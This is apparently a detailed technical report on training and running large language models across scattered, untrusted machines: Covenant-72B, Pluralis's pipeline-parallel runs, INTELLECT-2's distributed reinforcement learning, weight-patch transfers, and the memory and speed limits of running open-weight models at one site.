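Covenant-72B beats K2 on three of the seven tests and Llama 2 on two. That is a respectable result for a model trained on fewer tokens than either, and much better than INTELLECT-1's. It does not bring internet training close to the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls Covenant-72B a standard model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024.

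The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the three developers used different data, tokenizers, training recipes and numbers of tokens. Covenant AI drew its main data from DCLM, a web text collection that appeared in 2024, after Llama 2. It finished with 14.2 billion tokens of higher-quality material, about a quarter of it instructions. That last stage was little more than 1 percent of the training but raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before it, Covenant-72B was behind both older models on that test. Measuring any loss of quality from SparseLoCo at this scale would require training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, which would be expensive.

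Covenant AI then turned the model into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, offline rather than over the network. The chatbot scored 64.7 percent on a test of following instructions, against 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for Llama 2's. It did worse than K2 on school math problems, 63.9 against 79.0, and worse than both on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

### Consilience and DiLoCoX

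Other developers have trained, or claim to have trained, models with tens of billions of parameters. Nous Research used its Psyche network and the DeMo optimizer to train Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters. Only approved participants could join the run. DeMo applies a mathematical transform to each block of the update to make the values less dependent on one another, then chooses which values to send.

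The checkpoint from the first run had seen 1.2 trillion tokens, so it used about 2.9e23 FLOP, nearly five times as much as INTELLECT-1. It scored lower than INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests in Covenant AI's comparison, and its 24.2 percent on MMLU is no better than guessing. Consilience shows that parameter and token counts are poor measures of success. It is unclear whether the network, the data or the model's design was at fault, because there was no run in a single cluster for comparison. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as proof that training at this scale over the internet is possible, and says the developers are moving on to several new models with performance as the goal.

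DiLoCoX is a method from China Mobile and Zero Gravity Labs (0G), which works on AI and blockchains. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *DiLoCoX* that it can train a 107-billion-parameter model across clusters joined by 1-gigabit-per-second links. Each cluster splits the model's layers among its GPUs, so the researchers could use chips with only 40 gigabytes of memory. The clusters act as DiLoCo learners and compress each update by approximating a large matrix as the product of two thin ones and rounding the numbers. Clusters can add up these updates in a ring, which Covenant's peers could not do with theirs. The clusters also apply each merged update one round late, so training continues during the exchange.

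Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 100-billion-parameter model in three clusters, where a full exchange would take 1.18 hours after only about 8 minutes of training. Their headline result is a 357-fold speedup over ordinary all-reduce on the same slow link, which is a weak baseline because nobody would choose to send full gradients over such a link at every step.

The amount of training the 107-billion-parameter model received matters more, but the DiLoCoX abstract gives no token count or benchmark scores, only the speedup and a "negligible degradation in model convergence". A short run would be enough to support both claims. At 20 tokens per parameter, a full run would need about 2.1 trillion tokens. According to MPost's *0G Labs Reports 107B Decentralized AI Breakthrough* (2026), 0G said in March 2026 that it had trained the model in July 2025 and that the model was larger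 than Covenant-72B. The company had begun to train it again in public and promised to release the weights and benchmark results at the end. Until it does, DiLoCoX is evidence that the method can run a very large model over slow links, but not that it has produced a good one.

### After Covenant-72B

On 10 April 2026, not long after Covenant AI's announcement, its founder, Sam Dare, said the company was leaving Bittensor. In The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*, Dare accuses Jacob Steeves, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper, of still controlling a network he claims he no longer runs. Dare also says the team will continue its training work elsewhere. The July 2026 version of the SparseLoCo paper still lists Covenant AI as an affiliation, but its experiments use models of at most 2 billion parameters.

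The run also exposed a problem with the payments. TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap* describes participants who had little room to improve once they had paid for B200s, so the quality of their contributions stopped rising. Covenant AI planned to turn more parts of the system into competitions.

Covenant's old place on Bittensor, Subnet 3, went to Teutonic, a project that took this idea much further. TAO Daily's *teutonic is live* gives a long-term target of 1 trillion parameters, with 30 billion within a month. The model that came out in August 2026 has 8.6 billion. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, competitors spent 70 days separately training the current best version, using any data and hardware they liked. A challenger replaced that version only if it showed a statistically reliable reduction in loss, which happened in 203 of 2,163 contests.

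If a power cut took out one competitor, Teutonic would lose only that competitor's unfinished attempt. The weakness is that the competitors do not combine their work on a single update, and each must be able to train the whole model. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit in an earlier Bittensor contest, where winner-takes-all rewards also encouraged participants to hoard their models.

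Dendrite Holdings reports that Teutonic-I averages 62.3 percent on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6 for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many parameters. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores. The developers have not named the 12 datasets in the contest or said whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. If the scores hold up, better data and repeated selection improved quality more than pooling 20 servers did. The scores would not show that strangers can train a larger model together, and Covenant-72B remains much stronger evidence of that.

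## Splitting a model in training across consumer graphics cards

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B could use contributed servers because each server had enough memory for the whole model. Home computers do not have enough, because their graphics cards typically have 16 to 32 gigabytes and training has to store several sets of numbers, each as large as the model. The table shows the memory needed, at 32 bits per number, to train a model with 8.6 billion parameters and a piece of it with 0.9 billion.

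| What the machine stores | Whole model | One piece |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 34.4 GB | 3.6 GB |
| The optimizer's two running averages | 68.8 GB | 7.2 GB |
| Gradients | 34.4 GB | 3.6 GB |
| Total | 137.6 GB | 14.4 GB |

The machine also has to keep activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs. If the model has 32 layers and represents each token by 5,120 numbers, saving just the input to each layer for one text of 4,096 tokens takes another 1.3 gigabytes at 16 bits. Software can move the running averages to the computer's ordinary memory and store the weights and gradients on the card at 16 bits, but they would still fill 34 gigabytes.

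One way around the problem is to train a much smaller model, as the community project CrowdGPT does. Its *Crowd-v1* has 657,787,392 parameters, so the four sets of numbers in the table would take about 10.5 gigabytes, and each participant's computer can download and train the whole model. The project's page also gives a figure of 502 million, but the listed layer sizes add up to the larger number. Crowd-v1 is between the 512-million-parameter model used to test SparseLoCo and the 1.2-billion-parameter model from the first Gauntlet run in size. As of August 2026, its published weights were still random, so it had no abilities to compare with those of other small models.

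The other way is to give each card only a piece of a larger model, which means using pipeline parallelism over the internet.

### Stages, workers and trainers

The company Pluralis Research has done the most to develop this approach in public. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the system that trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model in the table. They cut its 32 layers into seven consecutive stages. The first stage (the head) also turns tokens into numbers, and the last (the tail) also predicts the next token and computes the error. Each of the five body stages between them has four layers and 0.9 billion parameters. A worker is a machine with one GPU that holds one copy of one stage. Programs called trainers, which need no GPU, carry the data between workers:

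1. A trainer sends a text to a worker in the head stage, which runs its layers and returns the activations, 5,120 numbers for each token.
2. The trainer keeps a copy and forwards the activations to a worker in the next stage, and so on until the tail computes the error.
3. The trainer then goes back through the stages in reverse. It sends each worker the input that worker received earlier, together with the gradient for the worker's output.
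4. The worker repeats its forward pass, computes gradients for its own parameters and keeps them. It returns only the gradient for its input, which the trainer passes to the stage before.

Repeating the forward pass adds about a third to the computation, but the worker doesn't have to keep activations in memory while it waits for the other stages.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving each stage several workers, because a single chain of home computers would stop whenever one of them went offline. Trainers choose a worker at every stage according to its speed, so a card that takes half as long gets twice as many texts. If a worker fails, the trainer stops using it for a while and sends the text to another worker in the same stage. Workers can move to a stage that is short of machines by downloading its current parameters. Training continues as long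 as every stage has at least one worker.

All stages have to process the same texts, so the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole run. If one of a stage's 16 equal workers drops out, the stage loses about 6 percent of its capacity, but the run slows only if that stage is then the slowest.

### The square-cube law

Activations have to cross the internet for every text, which would seem to make slow links a worse problem than in DiLoCo. Ryabinin and colleagues showed that the problem eases as models grow. In their simplified pipeline, each stage multiplies its input by an n × n matrix and sends the result on:

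computation per stage ∝ n³

communication per stage ∝ n²

Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight and the data sent by four, so the machine has twice as long to send each number. This is the square-cube law. In language models, too, computation grows faster than the data sent as the layers get wider. With the same number of layers in each stage, a model 5,120 numbers wide sends 2.5 times as much data per token as one 2,048 wide but does about 6.25 times as much computation.

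The law assumes that the cards stay the same. Faster cards finish sooner and leave less time for sending data. Wider layers also take more memory, so each card can hold fewer of them. The developer then needs more stages, and every text makes more trips across the network.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested their method on a model with 1 billion parameters, using low-power T4 GPUs and connections slower than 200 megabits per second. Because the model reused its layers several times, it did about as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but had far fewer parameters to store and synchronize. They also sent activations at 8 bits per number.

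The square-cube law alone would not have kept the cards busy in Pluralis's 2026 run. At 32 bits per number, the activations for one text of 4,096 tokens come to 671 megabits, which take 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. The typical body-stage worker needed about 0.28 seconds to process a batch, usually a single text. Without compression, the cards would have been idle more than 90 percent of the time.

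### Sending 51 numbers instead of 5,120

Pluralis designs the model so that its activations are easy to compress. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which is a list of numbers for each token. If every layer can add only certain combinations of numbers, the total is always such a combination too, and a much shorter list describes it completely.

Suppose each token were represented by two numbers and every layer could only add multiples of (0.6, 0.8). After one layer the total might be (3, 4), which is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), so the machine sends 5 and the receiver reconstructs the pair. If the next layer adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8), the total becomes 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which can still be sent as one number.

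In the real model, about 51 directions take the place of this single one. They form a matrix U with 5,120 rows and 51 columns. The sender multiplies the activations X by U, and the receiver multiplies the result by U's transpose:

sent = X U

reconstructed = (X U) Uᵀ = X

To keep every layer inside this subspace, the model stores each output matrix W as Z Uᵀ and trains only the narrow matrix Z. Before sending activations, the machines subtract a fixed part of the token representations, which both sides already have. Traffic falls 100-fold in each direction, so a text's activations take about 0.03 seconds to send instead of 3.4.

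Pluralis calls the compression lossless, which is true of the transmission, but the model is still more restricted than an ordinary one. It has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while an unrestricted model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that the company's earlier research found performance similar to that of standard models at the 8-billion-parameter scale. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own result.

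### Keeping the copies of a stage together

Workers in the same stage also have to keep their copies of its parameters similar. In Pluralis's first public run, workers averaged compressed gradients at every step, and these exchanges often failed. Some workers averaged with only 10 percent of their peers.

In the 2026 run, each worker took its own optimizer steps. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage averaged 5 percent of their weights in the background, choosing a different 5 percent each time, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. A body-stage worker sent about 1,450 megabits per averaging round, which takes about 7 seconds at 200 megabits per second, while a training step took about 50 seconds.

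The copies differ between rounds, so the worker that ran a text's forward pass also has to run its backward pass. Otherwise the gradients would be computed with slightly different weights. In a test on a model with about 1 billion parameters, choosing the worker for the backward pass independently of the forward pass left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

### Three public runs

Pluralis's *What is Agora?* lists three public runs. Pluralis measured the compute for the 2026 run with 8 billion parameters, and the compute figures for the other two are estimates from the usual formula.

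| Run | Date | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | 5 | 1.6e21 |
| Pluralis-8B | May and June 2026 | 500 billion | 58 | 3.1e22 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | 5 | 4.9e21 |

The company's list gives 531.8 billion tokens for Pluralis-8B, but the Agora paper's figure of 500 billion matches the number of steps and the batch size.

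Node0 ran for over three weeks. Snewin counts more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs but only 303 active participants, so some people may have brought several cards, or many of the cards may have done little. Its final loss was 2.75, and its loss curve followed that of a run in a data center. Pluralis-8B trained on the same collection of educational web text and reached 2.41. Its loss stayed slightly above that of a comparison run in a data center, which Pluralis stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison model had the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, so the small gap shows the effect of using unreliable, scattered machines but not the effect of the compression.

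Pluralis-13B was a systems test. It has the most parameters of the three but received about a sixth as much compute as Pluralis-8B.

Pluralis-8B processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at least eight times as many as Node0. It trained on 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its GPUs could have performed at peak speed. A cluster of H100s training a Llama model of similar size managed about 6.7, so Pluralis puts the run's efficiency at 63 percent of a data center's. The run's public dashboard showed a less favorable comparison, with the GPUs at 20.5 percent of their peak against 40 percent for a data center. The two data center baselines are inconsistent, since 6.7 tokens per trillion operations would be only about 32 percent of peak by the dashboard's formula. The run was probably half to two thirds as efficient as a data center.

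Some of that loss was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more workers in the body stages than it needed so that departures would not slow the run. GPUs in those stages were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in the tail and 87 percent in the head.

### Who supplied the computing power

On 19 May 2026, Pluralis's dashboard for the run attributed 92 percent of the computing power to the company and 8 percent to contributors. Pluralis had admitted the first outsiders around that day, so the 8 percent figure understates their later role.

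Measurements from a stable part of the run give a better estimate of how much of the computing power Pluralis supplied. Pluralis operated all 8 workers in the head stage and all 16 in the tail, which together supplied 30 percent of the total. It also operated 4 workers in each body stage, typically about a quarter of the workers there. It therefore supplied about 48 percent of the run's computing power if its body workers were of average speed, or 56 percent if they were as fast as its head and tail machines.

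In total, 330 contributed machines took part in the run, with about 60 connected at a time alongside 44 of Pluralis's own, which Avraham and colleagues describe as hosted in a data center. Fair Observer's opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) is wrong to claim that the run used thousands of GPUs and took place entirely outside a corporate data center.

The contributed machines were not all home computers either. Over the whole run, 55 percent had GeForce RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, but by late June only about 40 percent of those connected did. Another 35 percent had the L40S, a data center card. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer, which suggests that many were servers. Pluralis lists cloud rentals and small commercial operators among its contributors.

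Pluralis had the whole model, because it had workers in all seven stages and saved the checkpoints. Avraham and colleagues also write that no single party ever has the complete weights, but that was true of the contributors alone, who could join only the body stages.

### What limits these runs

Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join the Pluralis-8B run, and 208 got in at least once. The company never let in more than about 60 at a time, and most of the rejected requests came while the run was full.

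One reason for the cap was that more workers make it harder to keep the copies of a stage in sync. The tail was the bottleneck, but Pluralis did not add machines to it because the extra copies might have drifted apart and slowed learning by more than the added speed would make up for. Workers also find one another through a directory spread over all their machines, and lookups took nine to ten times as long after contributors joined.

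In the 1-billion-parameter tests, learning also slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected workers completed the averaging rounds. Pluralis therefore programmed workers to leave after failing two rounds out of three.

A new worker starts with an outdated copy of its stage, so it spends 400 steps absorbing other workers' averages and another 100 warming up its optimizer. At 50 seconds per step, it needs about seven hours before it contributes fully. Judging by the number of arrivals, workers stayed about three days on average, so contributors spent roughly a tenth of their time catching up. Someone who turns on a gaming computer only in the evening would contribute almost nothing.

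Among the machines Pluralis admitted, those with faster connections did not process more text, so bandwidth was no longer a limit. But Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. It estimated that a worker might have to send and receive 113 to 186 megabits per second at busy moments, which a home line that uploads at 60 could not do. It also required 80 gigabytes of system memory and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of its own, which ruled out 16-gigabyte cards. Latency still slowed machines down. Those with the longest delays processed about 40 percent fewer batches than those with the shortest, though they also tended to have slower cards.

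Pluralis judged the 8-billion-parameter run by its loss, not by benchmark scores, so the model's abilities are hard to compare with those of other models. The run used about half as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and about a fifteenth as much as Covenant-72B. Filtered training text may have helped, but the model is unlikely to be much better than INTELLECT-1, which was ordinary for its size. A run that used as much compute as Grok 4's would take about 1,800 years at the same pace.

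The run survived one event that resembled a power cut. Around step 40,000, many contributors disappeared at once, and the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps. Avraham and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest it may have been an operator's decision, an outage at a provider or a network fault.

Losing Pluralis's own machines would have been much worse. *Agora*, the company's overview of its design, sets the goal of continuing to train, more slowly, if a government cuts off access to cloud GPUs. The 2026 run could not have continued in that case, because contributors had no access to the head or tail stages and the dashboard listed all the trainers as Pluralis's. If those machines were in one building, a power cut there would have stopped the run. The 13-billion-parameter test in September removed one of these dependencies by letting workers send activations directly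 to one another.

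## Reinforcement learning with answers generated at scattered sites

The training runs described so far were mostly pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at a task. This stage is easier to spread over many sites because most machines only generate answers and never exchange gradients.

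### How the loop works

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the dominant method for training reasoning models. One round has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, for example 16 answers to a math problem.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
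3. The software compares each score with the rest of the group: advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. The training machines adjust the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. They then send the new weights to the machines that write answers.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

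Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, but generating answers still takes more GPU-hours. As Epoch AI explains, memory speed limits generation. The machine must read the weights from memory for every token it generates, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished answer together. Developers also discard many answers without training on them, such as those to questions that the model always gets right.

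No answer depends on any other, so the machines that write them (generators) do not need to communicate with one another. Each generator needs a copy of the weights and a question, and it sends back text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes if each token is stored as a 4-byte number. The weights are the only large item that must cross the network.

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the generators wait for new weights after every round. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they keep generating answers with their current weights while the new ones are being sent. The training machines therefore learn from answers written by a slightly older version of the model, a lag called staleness.

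### INTELLECT-2

In 2025 Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, applied this approach to a model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute machines to write answers, while a trusted central cluster made all the updates to the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and used about 259,000 math problems and 26,000 programming problems.

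Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines that generated answers, but Jaghouar and colleagues thank only 18 contributors, so the machines were probably at far fewer than 800 sites. The generators used about 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, or 82 percent of the total. That figure more likely reflects how much the generators could have computed while they were working than how much they did compute. Otherwise, they would have had to write about 13 answers for every one the cluster used.

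In each round the generators wrote 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 questions, and the cluster made eight updates from them. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights through relay servers took 14 minutes on average. Enough checked answers for the next batch were ready 22 minutes later in a run with shorter answers and 29 minutes later in the main run. The cluster needed only 21 or 22 minutes per round, so it had finished about two more rounds by then. The developers therefore trained on answers from two rounds earlier, which kept the cluster busy almost all the time.

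Because strangers supplied the generators, the developers had to check for cheating:

| What a dishonest contributor might do | How the validators check |
|---|---|
| Run a smaller or more heavily rounded model | Compare fingerprints of the model's internal results, which the generator records every 32 tokens |
| Write with a small model and use the full one only for the fingerprints | Check how likely the full model was to choose those tokens |
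| Stop answers early to save time | Require the maximum length, or an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 10 percent |
| Pick easy questions | Recalculate which questions the contributor should have received |

Validators can process a finished answer in one pass, up to 100 times faster than a generator can write it. They checked a random sample of the answers, usually within a minute, and penalized and removed any contributor whose work failed. Scoring was a weaker point because the contributors' own machines ran the programs that the model wrote, and the listed checks only require the reported scores to fall within a set range. A contributor who marked a wrong program as correct might have passed those checks.

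The finished model scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B on the 2024 AIME, a math competition (78.8 percent against 76.6), and on a programming test (67.8 against 66.1). It scored slightly lower on following instructions (81.5 against 83.4). Jaghouar and colleagues point out that QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The run shows that the system works, but nearly all of the model's ability came from QwQ-32B, its starting point. Prime Intellect later ran a larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, according to Epoch AI.

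### How old the answers can be

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested lags of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and it learned as well as it did without any lag. Later experiments are less reassuring. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 800 steps and then compared its math scores:

| Maximum lag | Math500 | AIME 2024 |
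|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| 2 steps | 88.8% | 67.4% |
| 4 steps | 89.0% | 63.0% |

Longer lags can ruin the model. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on answers that were 8, 16 or 32 updates old. Its scores collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 steps respectively and never recovered. Without a lag, training stayed stable.

The collapse has two compatible explanations. The first concerns how GRPO corrects for old answers: it weights each token by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it than the old one was. These ratios become extreme as the two versions move apart. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes a run with a lag of 10 steps in which a few answers came to dominate each update, and performance then dropped abruptly.

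Xu and colleagues emphasize the direction of the updates. Suppose the old version's answers are too short, so training pushes the model toward longer ones. If the next several batches also come from the old version, they push it the same way again, even after the model has changed enough. Successive gradients were nearly perpendicular in normal training, but with a lag of 8 they began to point in similar directions about 40 steps before the scores fell. Xu and colleagues propose shrinking the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one and skipping the update if the two are too similar. With this change, training with long lags matched training without any.

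The amount of lag a run can tolerate also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The largest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between deliveries of new weights. In runs that still collapsed, halving the rate roughly doubled the time to collapse, so a long period of improvement does not prove that a run is stable.

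A low learning rate may explain why INTELLECT-2 could tolerate a lag of two rounds, or about 16 updates. Its rate was 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate Miahi and Belilovsky use as typical. By the rule Song and colleagues found, 16 updates at the lower rate carry about as much risk as one or two at the typical rate.

Faster delivery of the weights cannot remove all of the lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a machine writes an answer from the lag that builds up while the finished answer waits for the trainer. Because of the first kind, a long answer is already partly out of date when it is finished.

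### Sending only the weights that changed

Full copies of the weights are slow to send, but successive versions are nearly identical in the 16-bit format the generators use. The training machines store each weight at 32 bits, while the generators' format, BF16, has only 128 values between one power of two and the next.

A typical weight is about 0.01, where neighboring BF16 values are 0.00006 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, one update moves the weight by roughly 0.000003, a twentieth of that gap, so the rounded value usually stays the same. The 32-bit original keeps these small changes, and over many updates they add up until they alter the 16-bit copy.

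If every update pushed in the same direction, about 5 percent of such weights would change each time. Updates often cancel out, and Miahi and Belilovsky measured changes in only about 1 percent of weights per update, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues found 1.85 percent in a 72-billion-parameter model, and Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AReaL-DTE*, found less than 2 percent in two other models. Pretraining would not benefit in the same way, because its learning rates are about 100 times higher.

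The trainer can therefore send a patch that lists the position and new value of each weight that changed. The generator replaces its old values with the new ones and then has exactly the same 16-bit weights as if it had downloaded the whole model.

| Measured by | Model | Full weights | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB |
| Ruan and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | 15.6 GB | 202 MB |
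| Peng and colleagues | Qwen3 mixture-of-experts, 30 billion | 44.5 GB | 2.5 to 2.9 GB |

The first row comes from a live run over the public internet, with generators in many parts of the world. At 60 megabits per second, the full weights would take 31 minutes to send and the patch 14 seconds. INTELLECT-2 sent full weights, and each transfer took 14 minutes. A patch a hundredth of the size would have taken about 8 seconds.

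### AuroraRL

Ruan and colleagues built a complete training system, AuroraRL, around such patches. In their main tests, the training machines were in the United States and the generators were in Canada, connected by an ordinary link of 0.5 to 1 gigabit per second. When a region has several generators, the trainer sends the patch to one, which passes it on to the others.

Preparing and sending a patch for the 8-billion-parameter model took 7 to 12 seconds, and the generators kept producing answers in the meantime. Five training steps took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the system sent full weights. Across all the models, AuroraRL was 2.4 to 9.5 times as fast as sending full weights and 1.3 to 8.9 percent slower than an ideal system in a single data center. The researchers calculated that ideal from AuroraRL's timings by replacing its transfer times with those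 of a fast internal network, so the comparison isolates the slowdown caused by distance.

Renting scattered machines was cheaper than renting a cluster with a fast network. AuroraRL processed 1.21 times as many tokens per dollar with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times as many with a 14-billion-parameter one. Much of the second advantage comes from rounding up the cluster's size. The scattered machines were equivalent to about 12 H100s, but the cluster came in blocks of eight, so the comparison uses the price of 16. At the price of 12, the ratio would be about 1.2 again.

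AuroraRL gives each question to a generator for a limited time and returns it to the pool if no answer arrives by the deadline. In one test, the cloud provider reclaimed one of four generators at step 6. Throughput fell from about 13,400 tokens per second to 4,700 as the unfinished answers were lost, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 with the remaining three generators. It returned to its original level after a replacement joined at step 14.

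A generator that comes back after an outage can apply the patches it missed, in order. For the 8-billion-parameter model, downloading the full weights becomes quicker than patching once the generator has missed nearly 80 versions, or about 80 minutes at the speed measured.

Losing one machine out of four is a mild test, but Ruan and colleagues also cite a much larger case. The software company Cursor trained Composer 2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, using GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The run continued without a restart through partial outages of the services that generated answers and simulated tasks.

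### Which part a power cut must hit

A power cut at one site that generates answers removes only that site's share, so the next batch takes longer to fill but learning continues. Learning stops at once if the training cluster loses power, even if the other sites still have it, because that cluster makes every update in both INTELLECT-2 and AuroraRL. After a fault there, AuroraRL restarts from a checkpoint.

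Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that the central programs that registered machines and assigned their work were also potential single points of failure. If the relay servers failed, the generators could keep writing with old weights until their answers became too stale to use. These services need little computing power, so a developer could cheaply run copies at a second site.

Protecting the training cluster costs more, but far less than protecting everything. INTELLECT-2's training cluster accounted for less than a fifth of the compute, so a standby cluster elsewhere would add less than a fifth more. The standby would need a recent checkpoint, which is about 384 gigabytes for this model. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could send that in about 5 minutes, within each 21-minute round. The generators' 16-bit copies of the model would be a poorer backup because they lack changes too small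 to alter the rounded values.

A developer could also divide the updates among several sites. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a version of DiLoCo called PULSELoCo, in which four trainers each make up to eight updates and then exchange only the changes large enough to alter the 16-bit weights. It learned as well as ordinary DiLoCo, and in the largest test each trainer sent 1.77 gigabytes instead of 30.5. The trainers cannot go much longer between merges, because the generators receive new weights only when the trainers merge, and a longer gap would make the generators' answers too stale. The tests used only math problems and models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the live internet run had a single trainer.

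## Running a whole model at one small site

INTELLECT-2's answer-writing machines could work alone because each site held a full copy of the model. Anyone who downloads a finished model's weights can also run it at a single site. How large a site they need depends mainly on how much memory the model fills and how fast the machine can read that memory.

### How much memory a model fills

The weights have to stay in memory the whole time, and every conversation adds its own key-value cache, the stored intermediate results for the text so far:

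memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × tokens in each × cache per token

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is one of the largest models that anyone can download. According to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the weights have been available since 29 October 2026. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives a total of 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. The weights alone need:

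| Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB |
| 8 | 1,050 GB |
| 4 | 525 GB |

The cache grows with the length of the conversation. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page from a website that calculates hardware requirements, estimates 352 kilobytes per token for the previous model, which had 675 billion parameters. At that rate, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes about 2.8 gigabytes and one of 100,000 tokens takes about 35 gigabytes. An agent that works through a large set of files for hours can easily reach 100,000 tokens.

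### What 4-bit weights cost

Quantization, which the learners in DiLoCo use to shrink their updates, also shrinks a finished model. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block. If the scale is 0.02 and a weight is 0.053, dividing gives 2.65, which rounds to 3. The machine stores the 3 and later uses 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 as the weight. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the choice of scale matters a lot.

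The scales take up space too. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, so each weight takes 4.5 bits in total. At that size, Mistral Large 4 would need about 590 gigabytes. Other formats keep some layers at higher precision. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model should need 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 5.7, including working memory.

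Rounding also affects quality, mostly in long conversations. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running the 675-billion-parameter Mistral Large 3 with the vLLM software, recommends eight H200 GPUs at 8 bits for texts of up to 256,000 tokens. At 4 bits, four of the newer B200s are enough, but the guide describes that version as best below 64,000 tokens. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* reports a drop in performance above that length and a slight drop on images. Using half as many GPUs therefore sacrifices some reliability on the long tasks that agents do.

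Neither document quantifies the loss. Benchmark results usually come from a developer's own servers, and a 4-bit copy in someone's home may do somewhat worse.

### Why reading memory sets the speed

The machine has to read every active weight again for each token it writes, because the next token depends on this one. That puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

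A mixture-of-experts model does well here. In Mistral Large 4, according to News.at, each token uses four of 128 experts (separate groups of weights) plus one that all tokens share. If *E* is the number of parameters in the 128 experts and *D* is the number in everything else:

E + D = 1,050 billion

(4 ÷ 128) × E + D = 52 billion

This gives about 1,030 billion parameters in the experts and 20 billion that every token uses. At 4 bits per parameter, the model fills 525 gigabytes but reads only 26 gigabytes per token. A model of the same size without experts would read all 525 and run 20 times slower.

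The same trade-off appears on a single graphics card. An Nvidia RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second. Two recent open-weight models fit on it at 4 bits:

| Model | Parameters | Active | Memory | Read per token | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 31 billion | all | 15.5 GB | 15.5 GB | 65 tokens/s |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 35 billion | 3 billion | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 670 tokens/s |

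Real speeds are lower than the formula's ceiling. Li and colleagues ran models on an older card, the RTX 2080 Ti, which reads 616 gigabytes per second. The formula gives a ceiling of 154 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model and 88 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The team measured 67 and 50, roughly half. The formula overestimates most when the ceiling is high, because the machine then reads little per token, and arithmetic and software overhead take up more of the time.

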